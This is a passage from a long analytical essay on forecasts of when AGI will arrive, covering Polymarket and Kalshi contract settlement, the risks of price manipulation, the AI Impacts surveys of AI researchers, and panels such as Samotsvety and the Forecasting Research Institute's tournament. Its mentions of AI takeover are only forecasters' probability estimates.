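Polymarket traders could disagree over whether Brockman, as a company president speaking at a launch, announced AGI as an official representative or gave a personal opinion. On Kalshi's OpenAI contract, they could dispute whether his words were an announcement by the company. The any-company rule is harder to satisfy, because Brockman welcomed people to an era without explicitly stating that OpenAI had developed AGI. Manifold's 2025 market would have been the easiest to settle as yes, since it accepted a claim by a top executive and gave Brockman as an example.

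Three days later, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived" and credited Astra (The Next Web, *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming*, 2026). Nvidia qualifies as a company under Kalshi's broader rule, but the rule requires a company to say that it has itself achieved AGI, and Huang was praising a customer's model. According to TechSpot (2026), this was his second such declaration of the year, after one that cited the popularity of AI agents.

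The Polymarket contract apparently stayed open for at least a few days after both statements. On 7 September, Benzinga's *Jensen Huang Saya AGI Has Arrived* (2026) still advertised crypto bettors' predictions about what OpenAI would announce before 2027.

### Who settles a dispute

Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* explains that a Kalshi staff member decides whether events satisfy the rules. Kalshi's published terms for another OpenAI contract allow the exchange to review the outcome before settlement "at its sole discretion". Traders are betting on one person's reading of the rule, as on many Manifold markets, but a single decision-maker can at least apply the rule consistently.

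Polymarket settles contracts through a voting system run on a cryptocurrency called UMA. Someone on an approved list proposes an answer, which stands unless someone else challenges it. If a challenge leads to a vote, UMA holders stake their tokens on an outcome, and the losing side forfeits tokens to the winners. Each voter therefore wants to be in the majority. The true answer is usually the easiest one for strangers to agree on, and holders also have a long-term reason to vote honestly, because their tokens lose value if people stop trusting the system. But if the truth is unclear, voters have to guess how the others will vote.

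A dispute over whether a jacket counted as a suit shows how this works. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had vowed not to wear a suit until the war ended, and Polymarket's users bet over $100 million on whether he would wear one in a given month. He attended the Pope's funeral in a formal jacket that most news organisations declined to call a suit, so the voters ruled that it wasn't one. Over the following months he wore similar clothes, and journalists began to call them suits. The voters were supposed to respect both their own precedent and the reporting, which now conflicted. They switched sides several times before settling on No. A menswear writer told *Wired* that the outfit met the technical definition of a suit but that most people wouldn't think of it as one.

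The Polymarket contract on AGI also relies partly on a consensus of reporting, so a similar dispute could begin if newspapers first quoted OpenAI's executives with scepticism and later adopted their language. People agree far less about what counts as AGI than about what counts as a suit. The tracker ClearMarket gives the contract a C for clarity because it has several sources and no tie-break between them, but another tracker, Orrery, rates its resolution risk "low" because it found no warning signs in the market's metadata. A metadata check can confirm that a contract has a deadline and a source, but not that voters would agree on what AGI means.

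Kalshi's procedure has drawn different complaints. One of its markets on the Oscars' television audience was to settle when a major news source published the figure. *The New York Times* published a number minutes after the ceremony and a higher one the next day, and Kalshi used the first. If Kalshi read its AGI rules as literally, the market would pay out on an OpenAI announcement even if the company withdrew it the next day.

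### How a wrong price can last for years

Both exchanges hold a trader's money until the contract settles or the trader sells it. In one trade from May 2026, listed on Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027?*, one trader bought 56 Yes contracts at 11 cents and another bought 56 No contracts at 89 cents. Together they paid about $1 per pair, which whoever is right will collect. The No buyer staked about $50 to win about $6.

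For a distant deadline, that is a poor use of money even if No is certain. Suppose that Yes costs 10 cents and the contract has four years to run. A buyer of No pays 90 cents and receives at most $1, a gain of 11.1% in total. Her yearly return is

(1/0.90)^(1/4) − 1 = 2.7%.

If a safe bond pays 4% a year, she would do better with the bond. She has no reason to correct the price, although she knows that it should be zero. At a safe rate r and with T years to wait, the price of Yes can stay as high as

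1 − 1/(1 + r)^T

before a person who is sure of No gains anything by betting. At 4%, this is 4 cents for one year, 15 cents for four years and 32 cents for ten.

The distortion also affects traders who are unsure of the outcome. A dollar paid in four years is worth 85.5 cents today, so a trader who thinks an event has a 10% chance of happening in that time values Yes at 8.5 cents and No at 77 cents. She will buy Yes only below 8.5 cents and No only when Yes costs more than 23 cents, and she does better to stay out at prices in between. For an event she thinks has a 90% chance, she stays out when Yes costs between 77 and 91.5 cents, so long-dated prices can stay too low as well as too high.

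Kalshi's April price of 44% for an OpenAI announcement before 2030 is therefore consistent with a range of beliefs. If traders could earn 4% a year elsewhere and no interest on the position, anyone who put the probability between 35% and 51% had no reason to move the price. Kalshi's contract on whether Elon Musk will visit Mars before August 2099 or his death, whichever comes first, is an extreme example. A dataset on Hugging Face shows Yes at 10 to 13 cents in April 2026. A trader who buys No at 90 cents and wins after thirty years earns about 0.35% a year.

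Interest can remove much of the problem. Since late 2024 Kalshi has paid interest on open positions as well as cash, at a variable rate that started at about 4%. If the rate stayed there for four years, the buyer of No at 90 cents would earn about 6.7% a year and would have good reason to correct the price. Polymarket introduced a similar reward in 2025, but only for selected long-running markets.

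Interest doesn't fully compensate a trader who could earn more elsewhere than a safe bond pays. If she expects 7% a year from shares, a position that pays 4% still costs her three percentage points a year. That is enough to leave Yes at 11 cents four years before settlement, even when the true probability is zero. People who expect AGI soon may have the best alternatives, since they can buy shares in the companies they expect to build it. An exchange can also cut its interest rate before the contract settles.

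These factors explain little of the price of a contract that is about to expire. Someone who bought No on Polymarket at 88 cents on 3 June could have earned 13.6% in seven months. The cost of tying up money until then accounts for about 2 cents of the 12-cent price of Yes. The other 10 cents must reflect uncertainty about what OpenAI would say, or a lack of traders willing to bet against Yes.

### A bet that nobody could collect

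As AI Impacts pointed out, a real-money market can't reward a correct forecast of an event that prevents the payout. How much this lowers a contract's price depends on what triggers the contract. Suppose a trader sees a 20% chance that OpenAI will announce AGI before 2030, a 10% chance that its AI will destroy humanity before any announcement, and a 70% chance of neither. Her probability that OpenAI will build AGI is 30%. But money is useful to her only in the 90% of futures in which she is alive, so a Yes contract is worth 20/90 of a dollar to her, or about 22 cents. A reader who took that price as the probability of AGI would get an estimate about eight points too low, because the price leaves out the futures in which AI destroys humanity.

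The objection is weaker if an announcement comes before the catastrophe. Under Kalshi's terms, the other OpenAI contract expires early if the event happens and normally settles by the next day. A trader who expected humanity to survive for a year after AGI could collect and spend her winnings. The objection applies fully only to a contract on extinction itself.

Some economists look for the same expectations in the bond market. Roytburg (2026) reports in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* that they argue an imminent explosion of growth from AI should already show in real interest rates (rates after inflation). People who expect to be much richer or dead soon have less reason to save, so borrowers must offer them higher rates. A trader who foresees either outcome can bet that long-term bonds will fall and take a profit once other investors come to agree, well before AGI arrives.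 This avoids the payout problem, but a rise in real rates wouldn't show whether investors expected riches or extinction, and government borrowing can raise rates too.

### Very little money

Polymarket's AGI contract is tiny next to the exchange's popular markets. The table compares it with others, using figures from the trackers, The Information, Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?*, Asterisk (2026) and Fortune.

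| Market | Money traded | Source |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI announces AGI before 2027 (to 3 June 2026) | $78,000 | ClearMarket |
| Anthropic's valuation when it sells shares to the public | $319,000 | Polymarket |
| OpenAI announces AGI in 2025 | $358,000 | Struct |
| Release of an OpenAI model, late 2025 | nearly $10 million | The Information |
| US ban on TikTok | $145 million | Asterisk |
| US government shutdown | $288 million | Asterisk |
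| Football World Cup final, 2026, both exchanges | $5.7 billion | Fortune |

The current AGI contract has an ordinary volume for a serious question, though the World Cup final attracted about 73,000 times as much money. A former chief technology officer of Metaculus, writing in Asterisk, sorted through the exchanges' markets from January 2024 to March 2026 and picked out 6,797 that might give the public useful information. Among those that track risks such as wars and epidemics, the median market had $82,000 of volume. He also found dozens of AI markets with $25 million between them, mostly on which company would have the best model on a given date, and judged them too poor in quality to help anyone make a decision.

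Total volume overstates how much thought goes into a price. Near the end of the 2025 contract, one trader sold 1,750 No contracts at 99.9 cents each, a sale worth about $1,750 that provided no information about AGI. On the current contract, only $10 was traded in the 24 hours before Orrery's reading of 18 May, yet the displayed price rose by half a percentage point.

Asterisk also compared volume with accuracy. Among markets that lasted at least 90 days, it found that those with more trading were more accurate. It found no statistically significant relationship for shorter markets. The AGI contracts last much longer than 90 days, so their low volume is a reason to trust them less. But volume is only a rough guide, because a high-volume market may contain only a few people betting thousands of dollars each.

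### Could someone rig the price?

Manipulating the AGI price would be cheap. On 18 May, the Polymarket contract had $9,100 in unfilled orders, so spending a few thousand dollars on Yes contracts would probably have pushed the price to a startling level. News sites report these prices in articles about when AGI will arrive, so someone might manipulate the price to get a headline. For a company raising money, that headline could be worth far more than the cost of the bet.

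Position limits would not stop this. A 2024 Kalshi filing replaced the position limits on the contracts it covered with accountability levels of 25,000 contracts per strike (a single deadline or threshold). At that level, the exchange can ask a trader to explain their position. At 44 cents each, 25,000 contracts cost $11,000, more than enough to move a thin market.

The usual defence of prediction markets is that other traders can profit by correcting a manipulated price. Had somebody pushed Yes from 12 to 30 cents on Polymarket in June, other traders could have bought No at 70 cents and earned 43% by the end of the year if OpenAI made no announcement. Enough buyers would bring the price back down at the manipulator's expense. This defence works well against a large distortion near a deadline, if people are watching, but badly against a modest one on a long-dated contract. If somebody pushed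 a four-year contract from 10 to 20 cents, the trader in the earlier example would have no reason to respond, and the false price could last for years.

A trader can also try to influence the outcome instead of the price. In March 2025, holders of Yes on a Polymarket contract about a US–Ukrainian minerals agreement asked for a ruling while the exchange's staff were out of the office. They argued that an apparent deal in February, which had since collapsed, should count. A Polymarket employee recommended No with two minutes left in the vote, too late for voters to change course, and the exchange then reversed its recommendation. The final vote was 99% for Yes.

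When a contract depends on an announcement, the person making the announcement can decide the outcome. Brian Armstrong, the head of Coinbase, once ended a call with investors by reading out words that traders had bet he would say, which he later called trolling. An OpenAI executive could similarly settle the AGI contracts by announcing AGI. The rules of Kalshi's any-company contract bar people with material non-public information from trading, as well as employees of the contract's sources, which include the company concerned. This makes cheating riskier but also keeps the best-informed people from correcting the price.

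Astral Codex Ten contrasts these cases with the markets that settle without trouble, about a thousand a month at Polymarket and close to five thousand at Kalshi. None of the cases concerns AGI, so they are not evidence that anyone has manipulated an AGI contract.

### Averaging contracts with other forecasts

Some dashboards average exchange prices with forecasts from Metaculus and Manifold to produce a single date for AGI. To include Kalshi, they first have to turn its prices into a date. In April, its OpenAI contract stood at 44% for the last deadline, so it had no median date, because traders gave a better than even chance that OpenAI would not announce AGI before 2030. If the yearly chance of an announcement stayed the same after 2029 as in the two years before, the median would fall in October 2030. But if OpenAI has decided to stop using the word "AGI", the median outcome could be that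 it never makes the announcement.

The choice of questions matters even more. Metaculus had medians of September 2027 for weakly general AI and November 2030 for general AI, Kalshi's date was October 2030, and Manifold's clock showed an expected year of 2036. These figures come from different months of 2026, as a dashboard's inputs often would. Their average is mid-2031. Without Manifold, it is late 2029, and without weakly general AI, it is autumn 2032. The choice of which question to leave out can thus move a dashboard's date by about three years, even if no forecast changes.

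Averaging reduces error when several people estimate the same quantity and make different mistakes. These questions concern an announcement, two sets of tests and a demanding conversation with judges, so their average is not a forecast of any single event. The Manifold figure is also a mean of years, while the others are medians.

A better argument for dashboards is that they reveal trends. If forecasts for several milestones all move two years earlier in the same month, something besides one question's fine print has probably changed. Sarma and colleagues consider the overall shift towards earlier AGI dates robust across methods and definitions, but the precise dates highly sensitive to both. A dashboard can show such a shift by plotting each question as a separate line, with its definition beside it. But four lines that move together are weaker evidence than they appear, because many of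 the same people forecast on several platforms and all of them read the same news.

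## The AI Impacts surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers about the future of their field four times since 2016. Its 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents, more people than have forecast either of Metaculus's AGI dates, and the organisers chose whom to invite. Even so, respondents gave machines an even chance of being able to do every task better than people by 2047, but every job only by 2116, although the two milestones look almost the same.

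### Whom the organisers invited

All four surveys went to people who had recently published at leading venues for AI research. The first, in 2016, covered NeurIPS and ICML, two large machine learning conferences. The writer Scott Alexander reports in *Through a Glass Darkly* that 352 people responded, or 21% of those invited. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe the next two surveys in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In 2022 they wrote to a random half of the previous year's authors at the same conferences, and 738 people (17%) responded. In 2023 they added three more conferences and a journal and tried to reach every author. They had working email addresses for 18,459 of the roughly 21,800 people they identified, and 2,778 of those they reached (15%) responded.

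In 2023 the organisers tested whether payment would raise the response rate. They offered $50, or an equivalent donation to charity, to one pilot group of about 1,000 researchers and nothing to another. The group offered payment responded substantially more often, so the organisers extended the offer to everyone. They estimated that the typical respondent needed 16 minutes to complete the survey.

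AI Impacts ran the latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at the same six venues in 2023. About 10%, or 2,052 people, answered. The organisers then removed those they had invited by mistake, which left 1,580.

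### Every task or every occupation

The surveys contain two questions about when machines will surpass people at all kinds of work. One is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other is about the full automation of labour (FAOL). An occupation is fully automatable "when unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers", and FAOL arrives "when all occupations are fully automatable". Both questions include instructions to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as being accepted on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

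In all four surveys, respondents put FAOL more than half a century after HLMI. Yet occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that could do every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every job too, and FAOL should arrive before HLMI or very soon after it. The table shows the years in which their combined forecasts reach 10% and 50%, with a dash for missing figures.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 | Dec 2024 |
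|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 | 1,580 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% | 10% |
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 | – |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 | 2042 |
| 10% chance of FAOL | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 | – |
| 50% chance of FAOL | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 | 2098 |
| Years between the 50% dates | 77 | 104 | 69 | 56 |

Some articles give the 2022 survey's date for HLMI as 2059. Small changes to the code and data cleaning moved it by a year, according to a preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024).

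The organisers assigned the questions at random. Some participants got the HLMI question and others got the FAOL question, according to the forum post *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, so no individual had to contradict herself to produce the 69-year gap between the answers. But because of the random assignment, the two groups should have held nearly the same views about AI, and with 1,714 usable answers on HLMI and 774 on FAOL in 2023, chance cannot account for the gap. On Metaculus, by contrast, inconsistent dates may come from different groups of volunteers choosing different questions.

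Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap, but they list several differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question includes the assumption that science continues "without major negative disruption". People answering the FAOL question might have allowed for wars or bans that stop progress, but this can explain only part of the gap. In the 2023 survey, the chance of HLMI rises from 10% in 2027 to 50% in 2047, so it should be somewhere near 30% in 2037, when the chance of FAOL is only 10%. For disruption alone to account for that, respondents would have to expect it to prevent about two thirds of the cases in which AI would otherwise succeed by 2037, and few people are that pessimistic about the next fourteen years of science.

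The order of the questions may matter more. Before reaching FAOL, respondents had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated. They then had to name an occupation they expected to be among the last automated, and estimate a date for it too. Someone who has just decided that machines won't replace surgeons for sixty years can hardly give an earlier date for all occupations. People answering the HLMI question did not have to think of any hard case. When FAOL respondents named a last occupation, their most common suggestions were in computing and mathematics, the category that includes their own work.

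Some respondents may also have misread the FAOL question. Based on testing it, Grace and colleagues suspect that people may associate occupations, but not tasks, with physical work, or may think that FAOL requires employers to have adopted the machines. Sarma and colleagues also make the second mistake, describing the FAOL estimate as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, although the question tells respondents to ignore adoption.

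A third set of answers from 2023 is closer to the HLMI date. The organisers asked researchers how long they had worked in their area of AI and what fraction of the distance to human-level performance it had covered in that time. At a constant pace, the median area would reach human level in 19 years, compared with 24 years for HLMI and 93 for FAOL. This is weak support for the earlier date, because nobody knows how many areas have to reach human level before machines can do everything. It does suggest that many respondents would not have defended the FAOL date of 2116 if shown their other answers.

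### A year or a probability

The date also depends on which half of the forecast the organisers fill in. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Half of them receive fixed probabilities and say in how many years the chance of the milestone will reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The others receive fixed years and give the chance that it will be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. (For HLMI the last figure is 40 years, a slip in an early survey that the organisers kept so that results would stay comparable.)

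In 2023, the group given fixed probabilities put an even chance on HLMI within 17 years, by 2040. The group given fixed years put an even chance on it within 34 years, by 2057. The groups had 875 and 837 members, again assigned at random, and saw the same definition. The same effect appeared in 2016 and 2022. In Alexander's example from 2016, respondents given fixed probabilities put an even chance on AI mastering a certain kind of image classification by 2020, while those given fixed years said 2026.

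Grace and colleagues do not know which version is more accurate, so they give both equal weight. The published date of 2047 is therefore a compromise between 2040 and 2057. The same survey would have produced one of those dates if it had used only one version.

To combine the answers, they first fit a gamma distribution, a smooth curve with two adjustable parameters, to each person's three points. They then average the heights of all the curves in each year and find the year in which the average reaches 50%. Both steps require judgement, as Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*

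The result is the date by which the respondents' average probability reaches 50%. People often call it a median, but it is not the date that half of the researchers consider too early and half too late. Suppose three respondents give HLMI a 55%, a 55% and a 10% chance of arriving by 2040. Two of the three think it more likely than not by then, but the average is 40%, so the combined date falls after 2040. A minority of firm sceptics can therefore make the date later even if most respondents expect the milestone sooner.

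The fitted curves matter most for FAOL. Respondents who were given fixed years made no estimates beyond 50 years, but the combined forecast reaches an even chance only after 93 years. For that half of the sample, the forecast between 2073 and 2116 comes entirely from the shape of the gamma distribution. A gamma curve also always approaches 100%, so it cannot represent the belief that a milestone may never happen. In 2023 the organisers entered "never" as 100 million years and found that the exact number made no difference to their results.

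Changes between surveys are more reliable than the dates, because the wording stays the same. Among respondents who were given probabilities and asked for the number of years, the typical wait for a 50% chance of HLMI was about 12 years shorter in 2023 than in 2022, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 8 to 17 years. The version of the question that produced later dates in 2023 gave a wait of 34 years, which was still shorter than the combined wait of 37 years in 2022. The new venues don't explain the change either, because respondents who had published at the two original conferences gave almost the same HLMI dates as the rest.

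It is less clear what the researchers had changed their minds about. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the two surveys, an obvious reason to expect faster progress. But for 32 narrower tasks that appeared in both surveys, such as folding laundry or writing a history essay, the expected dates moved earlier by only one year on average, and 11 of the 32 moved later. If respondents had based their HLMI forecasts on their views about particular abilities, those views would probably have moved more.

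By December 2024 the HLMI date had come forward another five years, to 2042. In early October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% of them thought AGI already existed and another 43.7% expected it within five years. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, whereas HLMI must do every task, including physical ones, at a lower cost than human labour. The new poll can't show how far opinion has moved since 2024, because its definition and respondents were different.

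### The people who did not answer

The 2023 survey had a response rate of 15%. To find out how non-respondents differed from respondents, Grace and colleagues drew random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. They looked up each person's gender, region, number of citations, the year they started their doctorate, and whether they worked in industry or academia.

Researchers in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. People with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person invited, and people in Asia were 84% as likely. The organisers then checked whether these groups made different forecasts, and for most they found no statistically significant difference. Some of the comparisons used small samples, however. When respondents were divided into quarters by citations, each quarter had about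 50 to 60 people, too few to detect a difference of several years when opinions vary so much.

When a characteristic is associated with both response rate and forecasts, one can estimate the resulting bias. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others, and they made up about 39% of those who answered the question. If their response rate was 84% of the average, their share of the field is about 46%. Correcting for this would make the average forecast less than a year earlier.

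The comparison can rule out a large bias from the characteristics the organisers looked up, but not one from researchers' opinions about AI. Two professors of the same age, sex and reputation may disagree about AI, and the one who finds the subject exciting may be more likely to reply. The organisers tried to prevent this by describing the topic in the invitation only as the future of AI progress. But the emails also linked to their earlier surveys, which had received a lot of publicity.

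They also note that only 7.6% of respondents had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive. This is good evidence that enthusiasts did not dominate the survey, but it doesn't show that they responded at the same rate as others, because the figure for nonrespondents is unknown. The payment pilot could have tested this more directly. If the extra people who replied for $50 gave the same dates as those who replied unpaid, willingness to answer would seem to have little to do with opinion.

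Meng's identity can put a number on an undetected lean here, because the height of the combined curve in any given year is a mean of the respondents' probabilities. With 2,778 answers from 18,459 people, f is 0.15 and √((1 − f)/f) is about 2.4. Suppose that the probabilities researchers give to HLMI by 2047 have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, and that the correlation between answering and opinion is 0.05. The curve is then off by

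0.05 × 2.4 × 30 = 3.6 percentage points.

The curve rises by two points a year on average between 2027 and 2047, so the error in the date would be about two years, or somewhat more if the curve has flattened by then. The effective sample size would be about 71, far smaller than 2,778 but still of some use.

If half of the field expects HLMI early and half late, response rates of 16.8% for the early group and 13.3% for the late group would produce a correlation of 0.05 between expecting HLMI early and responding. The late group would then be about 86% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, a smaller imbalance than the organisers found for industry or women. At the latest survey's response rate of 10%, the same correlation would cause an error of 4.4 points and reduce the effective sample size to about 46.

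Non-response bias would have to be much stronger to move the curve by 20 points and the date by about a decade. If half of the field were certain that HLMI would arrive by 2047 and half were certain that it would not, 21% of the first group and 9% of the second would have to respond. That is possible but unlikely, given how little the invitation revealed. Non-response is therefore probably a smaller problem than wording, which moved the date by 17 years in one experiment and 69 in the other.

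The identity covers only people the organisers tried to reach. According to Portfolio, the organisers of the latest survey think it probably includes too few staff from the companies that build the most advanced AI, because these companies now publish less at the six venues. Someone who hasn't published there isn't invited, so even a 100% response rate would leave her out. Recruited panels can invite such people by name.

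### Did the respondents have a view?

Alexander argues that most people don't have considered answers to questions like these and make them up on the spot. Many respondents had spent their careers on a computer vision program or a robot arm and may never have thought about the automation of all human work. He compares them to participants in a 2010 poll, who were more likely to support the right to serve in the military for "gays" than for "homosexuals". Such differences in wording can sway people without an opinion but not those with firm convictions.

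Other results from the 2023 survey fit this account. The 7.6% figure, which suggests that enthusiasts did not dominate the sample, also means that more than nine in ten respondents had not thought a great deal about the date of HLMI. About 200 people gave lower probabilities for later years, although a milestone cannot be less likely to have happened by 2050 than by 2040. The organisers excluded these answers, but the errors are a sign of haste.

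In 2023, Alexander and a group of judges compared the dates in the first two surveys with what AI had achieved. The 2016 respondents did well. Of the 32 milestones, six had come before their 50% date, and six had come after it or were overdue. Only one milestone, beating the best human players at the video game Angry Birds, fell outside the respondents' 90% range. The respondents also correctly picked 2023 as the year AI would be able to write a good high-school history essay.

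The 2022 respondents predicted badly. By 2023, AI had reached nine of the milestones, all before the dates by which the respondents had given them a 50% chance. The respondents expected a program to beat champion poker players in 2027, though one had done so in 2019. They gave 2025 for two other milestones that AI had reached in 2021. Some may have known that AI could already do what a question described and assumed that they had misunderstood it. That can't explain their answers on the five milestones that the judges credited to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released about three months after the survey closed. The respondents had expected those to take four to ten years.

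Alexander suspects that both groups were doing much the same thing. If researchers describe any moderately hard problem as about six years away, those who say so in 2016 will look prescient when AI solves it in 2022 or 2023, and those who say so in 2022 will look foolish. Between the two surveys, the predicted date for the median milestone moved three years later. That is halfway between no change, which would mean respondents had kept to their dates, and six years, which would mean they had always predicted the same number of years from the time of the survey. Respondents did change their forecasts sharply for a few tasks, moving publishable mathematical theorems from 2066 to 2037, for example, and victory in the Putnam mathematics competition from 2051 to 2027.

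His check of the 2022 dates is too harsh. The earliest of the 50% dates was 2024, so in 2023 no milestone could yet have come late, and every one that AI had reached was bound to count as early. It is fairer to count the milestones reached before the date by which respondents gave them a 10% chance. Eight of the nine were, whereas well-calibrated respondents would have had at most about three such surprises among the 32 milestones. Eight is still too many, although five of the nine milestones arrived with a single product, so those five are closer to one surprise than to five. Finding out whether the respondents' dates were too late in general or only for language models would require repeating the check with the achievements of the past three years.

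Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which the 2022 respondents expected AI to master tasks and the order in which it did. This is the most damaging result for the surveys because it suggests that the respondents hardly knew which problems were easier, something researchers can know even if they misjudge the speed of the whole field.

Grace and colleagues accept much of the criticism. They write that experts in a subject often forecast it poorly, that their respondents disagree too widely for many of them to be right, and that the framing effects are evidence that even the combined answers may be inaccurate. But they argue that an average of many noisy guesses can still be fairly accurate, and that AI researchers know the technology and its history better than almost anyone else. They recommend using the surveys alongside other evidence, such as trends in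 AI progress and forecasts by people with good forecasting records.

Averaging can't remove a framing effect, which shifts the answers of everyone who reads the same wording in the same direction. If researchers as a group have a single best estimate of when HLMI will arrive, at least one of the two answers, 17 and 34 years, must be off by eight and a half years or more. Surveying ten times as many people wouldn't reduce that error.

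## Small teams and recruited panels

Anyone can forecast on Metaculus, and most of the thousands of researchers AI Impacts surveyed hadn't thought much about when AI would surpass people. One remedy is to pick people who forecast well or know the subject, and to give them time and a reason to be accurate. Samotsvety, a small team of experienced forecasters, and the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs tournaments and panels, have both tried this. Careless answers become rarer, but the forecasts still depend heavily on wording, and the institute's forecasters have underestimated progress on several AI benchmarks.

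### Samotsvety's estimates in 2022 and 2023

Three forecasters founded Samotsvety as a team on the forecasting site INFER, where they took three of the top four places. They then invited others with strong records, mostly from Good Judgment Open. Some members joined through social connections, which tilted the team towards effective altruism.

In late 2022, eleven members gave a 32% chance of AGI within 20 years and a 73% chance by 2100. They defined AGI as AI that transforms the world as profoundly as cheap machines able to replace all human labour would. Eight members forecast again in January 2023, giving average chances of 31% by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100. A straight line between the 2030 and 2050 figures gives about 50% by late 2042, compared with the 32% forecast for that date a few months earlier.

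Samotsvety attributed the rise to more time spent thinking about the subject and using the latest systems. ChatGPT had come out between the two rounds. But the team had also changed its definition of AGI to a system that passes an adversarial Turing test against a person who has better general knowledge than 95% of the population and can consult experts. To pass, it had to persuade at least half of the judges that it was more human than at least a third of the human participants. A machine might do that years before it could replace all labour, so part of the rise may come from the new definition. The team also told its members to interpret the definition "in spirit", which avoids absurd edge cases but lets each member imagine a slightly different milestone.

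Samotsvety warned that members who found AI important or interesting may have been more likely to take part. Nearly the same people answered both times, so a change in who answered probably doesn't explain the rise, but both estimates could have this bias. The team also noted that its record came mostly from questions about geopolitics and technology that resolved within a year. That record shows good judgement about the near future but is weak evidence that the team's forecasts for 2050 are accurate.

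With so few forecasters, each has a lot of influence on the average. In 2023 the members' median years for AGI ranged from 2034 to 2060, with a mean of 2041. Without the person who said 2060, the mean would have been 2039.

Members disagreed far more about whether misaligned AI (AI with goals that conflict with human interests) would take over by 2100, assuming no other catastrophe came first. Because the team had ties to effective altruism, the member who compiled the 2022 forecasts also calculated separate figures for the five who had not been highly engaged in the movement before joining the team.

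| Forecast in 2022 | All eleven | The five | Individual answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover by 2100 | 25% | 14% | 3% to 91.5% |
| AGI within 20 years | 32% | 26% | 10% to 70% |
| AGI by 2100 | 73% | 77% | 45% to 80% |

The five thought AGI by 2100 was slightly more likely than the whole team did, but they thought takeover was much less likely. Their background seems to affect forecasts of danger more than forecasts of dates, though five people are too few to establish this.

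To combine the forecasts, the compiler dropped the highest and the lowest, converted the rest into odds and took their geometric mean. That left nine of the eleven forecasts in the larger group and, if he used the same rule for the smaller group, three of its five. If one of the nine had raised her probability of takeover from 10% to 50%, her odds would have grown ninefold and the combined odds by a factor of 1.28 (the ninth root of nine), raising the group's estimate from 25% to 30%. Among three people, the same change would multiply the combined odds by 2.08 (the cube root of nine) and raise the estimate from 14% to 25%, so one person could have closed the gap between the two groups.

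A 2025 pilot study had similar problems. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier tournaments. The median expert gave a 20% chance that the pace of AI progress would triple before 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. Both groups also forecast four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year. For every event, the experts' median was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. A single median for all 18 people would therefore have depended mostly on how many experts and how many superforecasters the organisers had invited.

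METR called some of the combined figures fragile because participants disagreed by several orders of magnitude. The participants also seem to have understood the questions differently. The experts generally took a tripling of the pace to imply AGI, while the superforecasters were split on whether it did.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute recruited a larger group for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months forecasting threats to humanity. According to Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the institute, participants worked in teams and went through four stages of discussion. The organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. This gave participants a reason to share what they knew, whereas a Metaculus user who wants to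 beat the others may prefer to keep what she knows to herself.

According to a forum commenter, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. He suspected that the experts who agreed to spend months on an unusual project were not typical of their fields.

Participants forecast whether Nick Bostrom, the author of *Superintelligence*, would affirm that AGI exists. They also forecast when "advanced AI" would arrive, defined as a single system that passes a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answers questions in many fields, solves the APPS programming problems and learns Montezuma's Revenge. These tests come from Metaculus's two AGI questions but leave out the requirement to assemble a model car. The table gives the medians when forecasting ended on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

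| | Superforecasters | All experts | AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% | 46% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | 74.8% | 85% | 87% |
| Number who answered | 27–32 | 12–15 | 5 |
| Year of advanced AI | 2060 | 2046 | 2046 |
| Number who answered | 32–34 | 23–24 | 9 |

Only five AI experts among the tournament's 169 participants forecast what Bostrom would say. After months of discussion, the superforecasters' median date for advanced AI was 2060. On the same day, the median among Metaculus's volunteers for general AI was 2040, twenty years earlier, even though general AI also requires a robot.

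The tournament's figures are not independent of the other forecasts either. Hadshar quotes written summaries from several teams that cited Metaculus's dates or the AI Impacts survey as reasons to expect AGI sooner. One team thought it might be wise to defer to Metaculus because of its record. If the tournament's dates move closer to Metaculus's, some of the agreement may come from teams copying Metaculus.

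### The same people and several definitions

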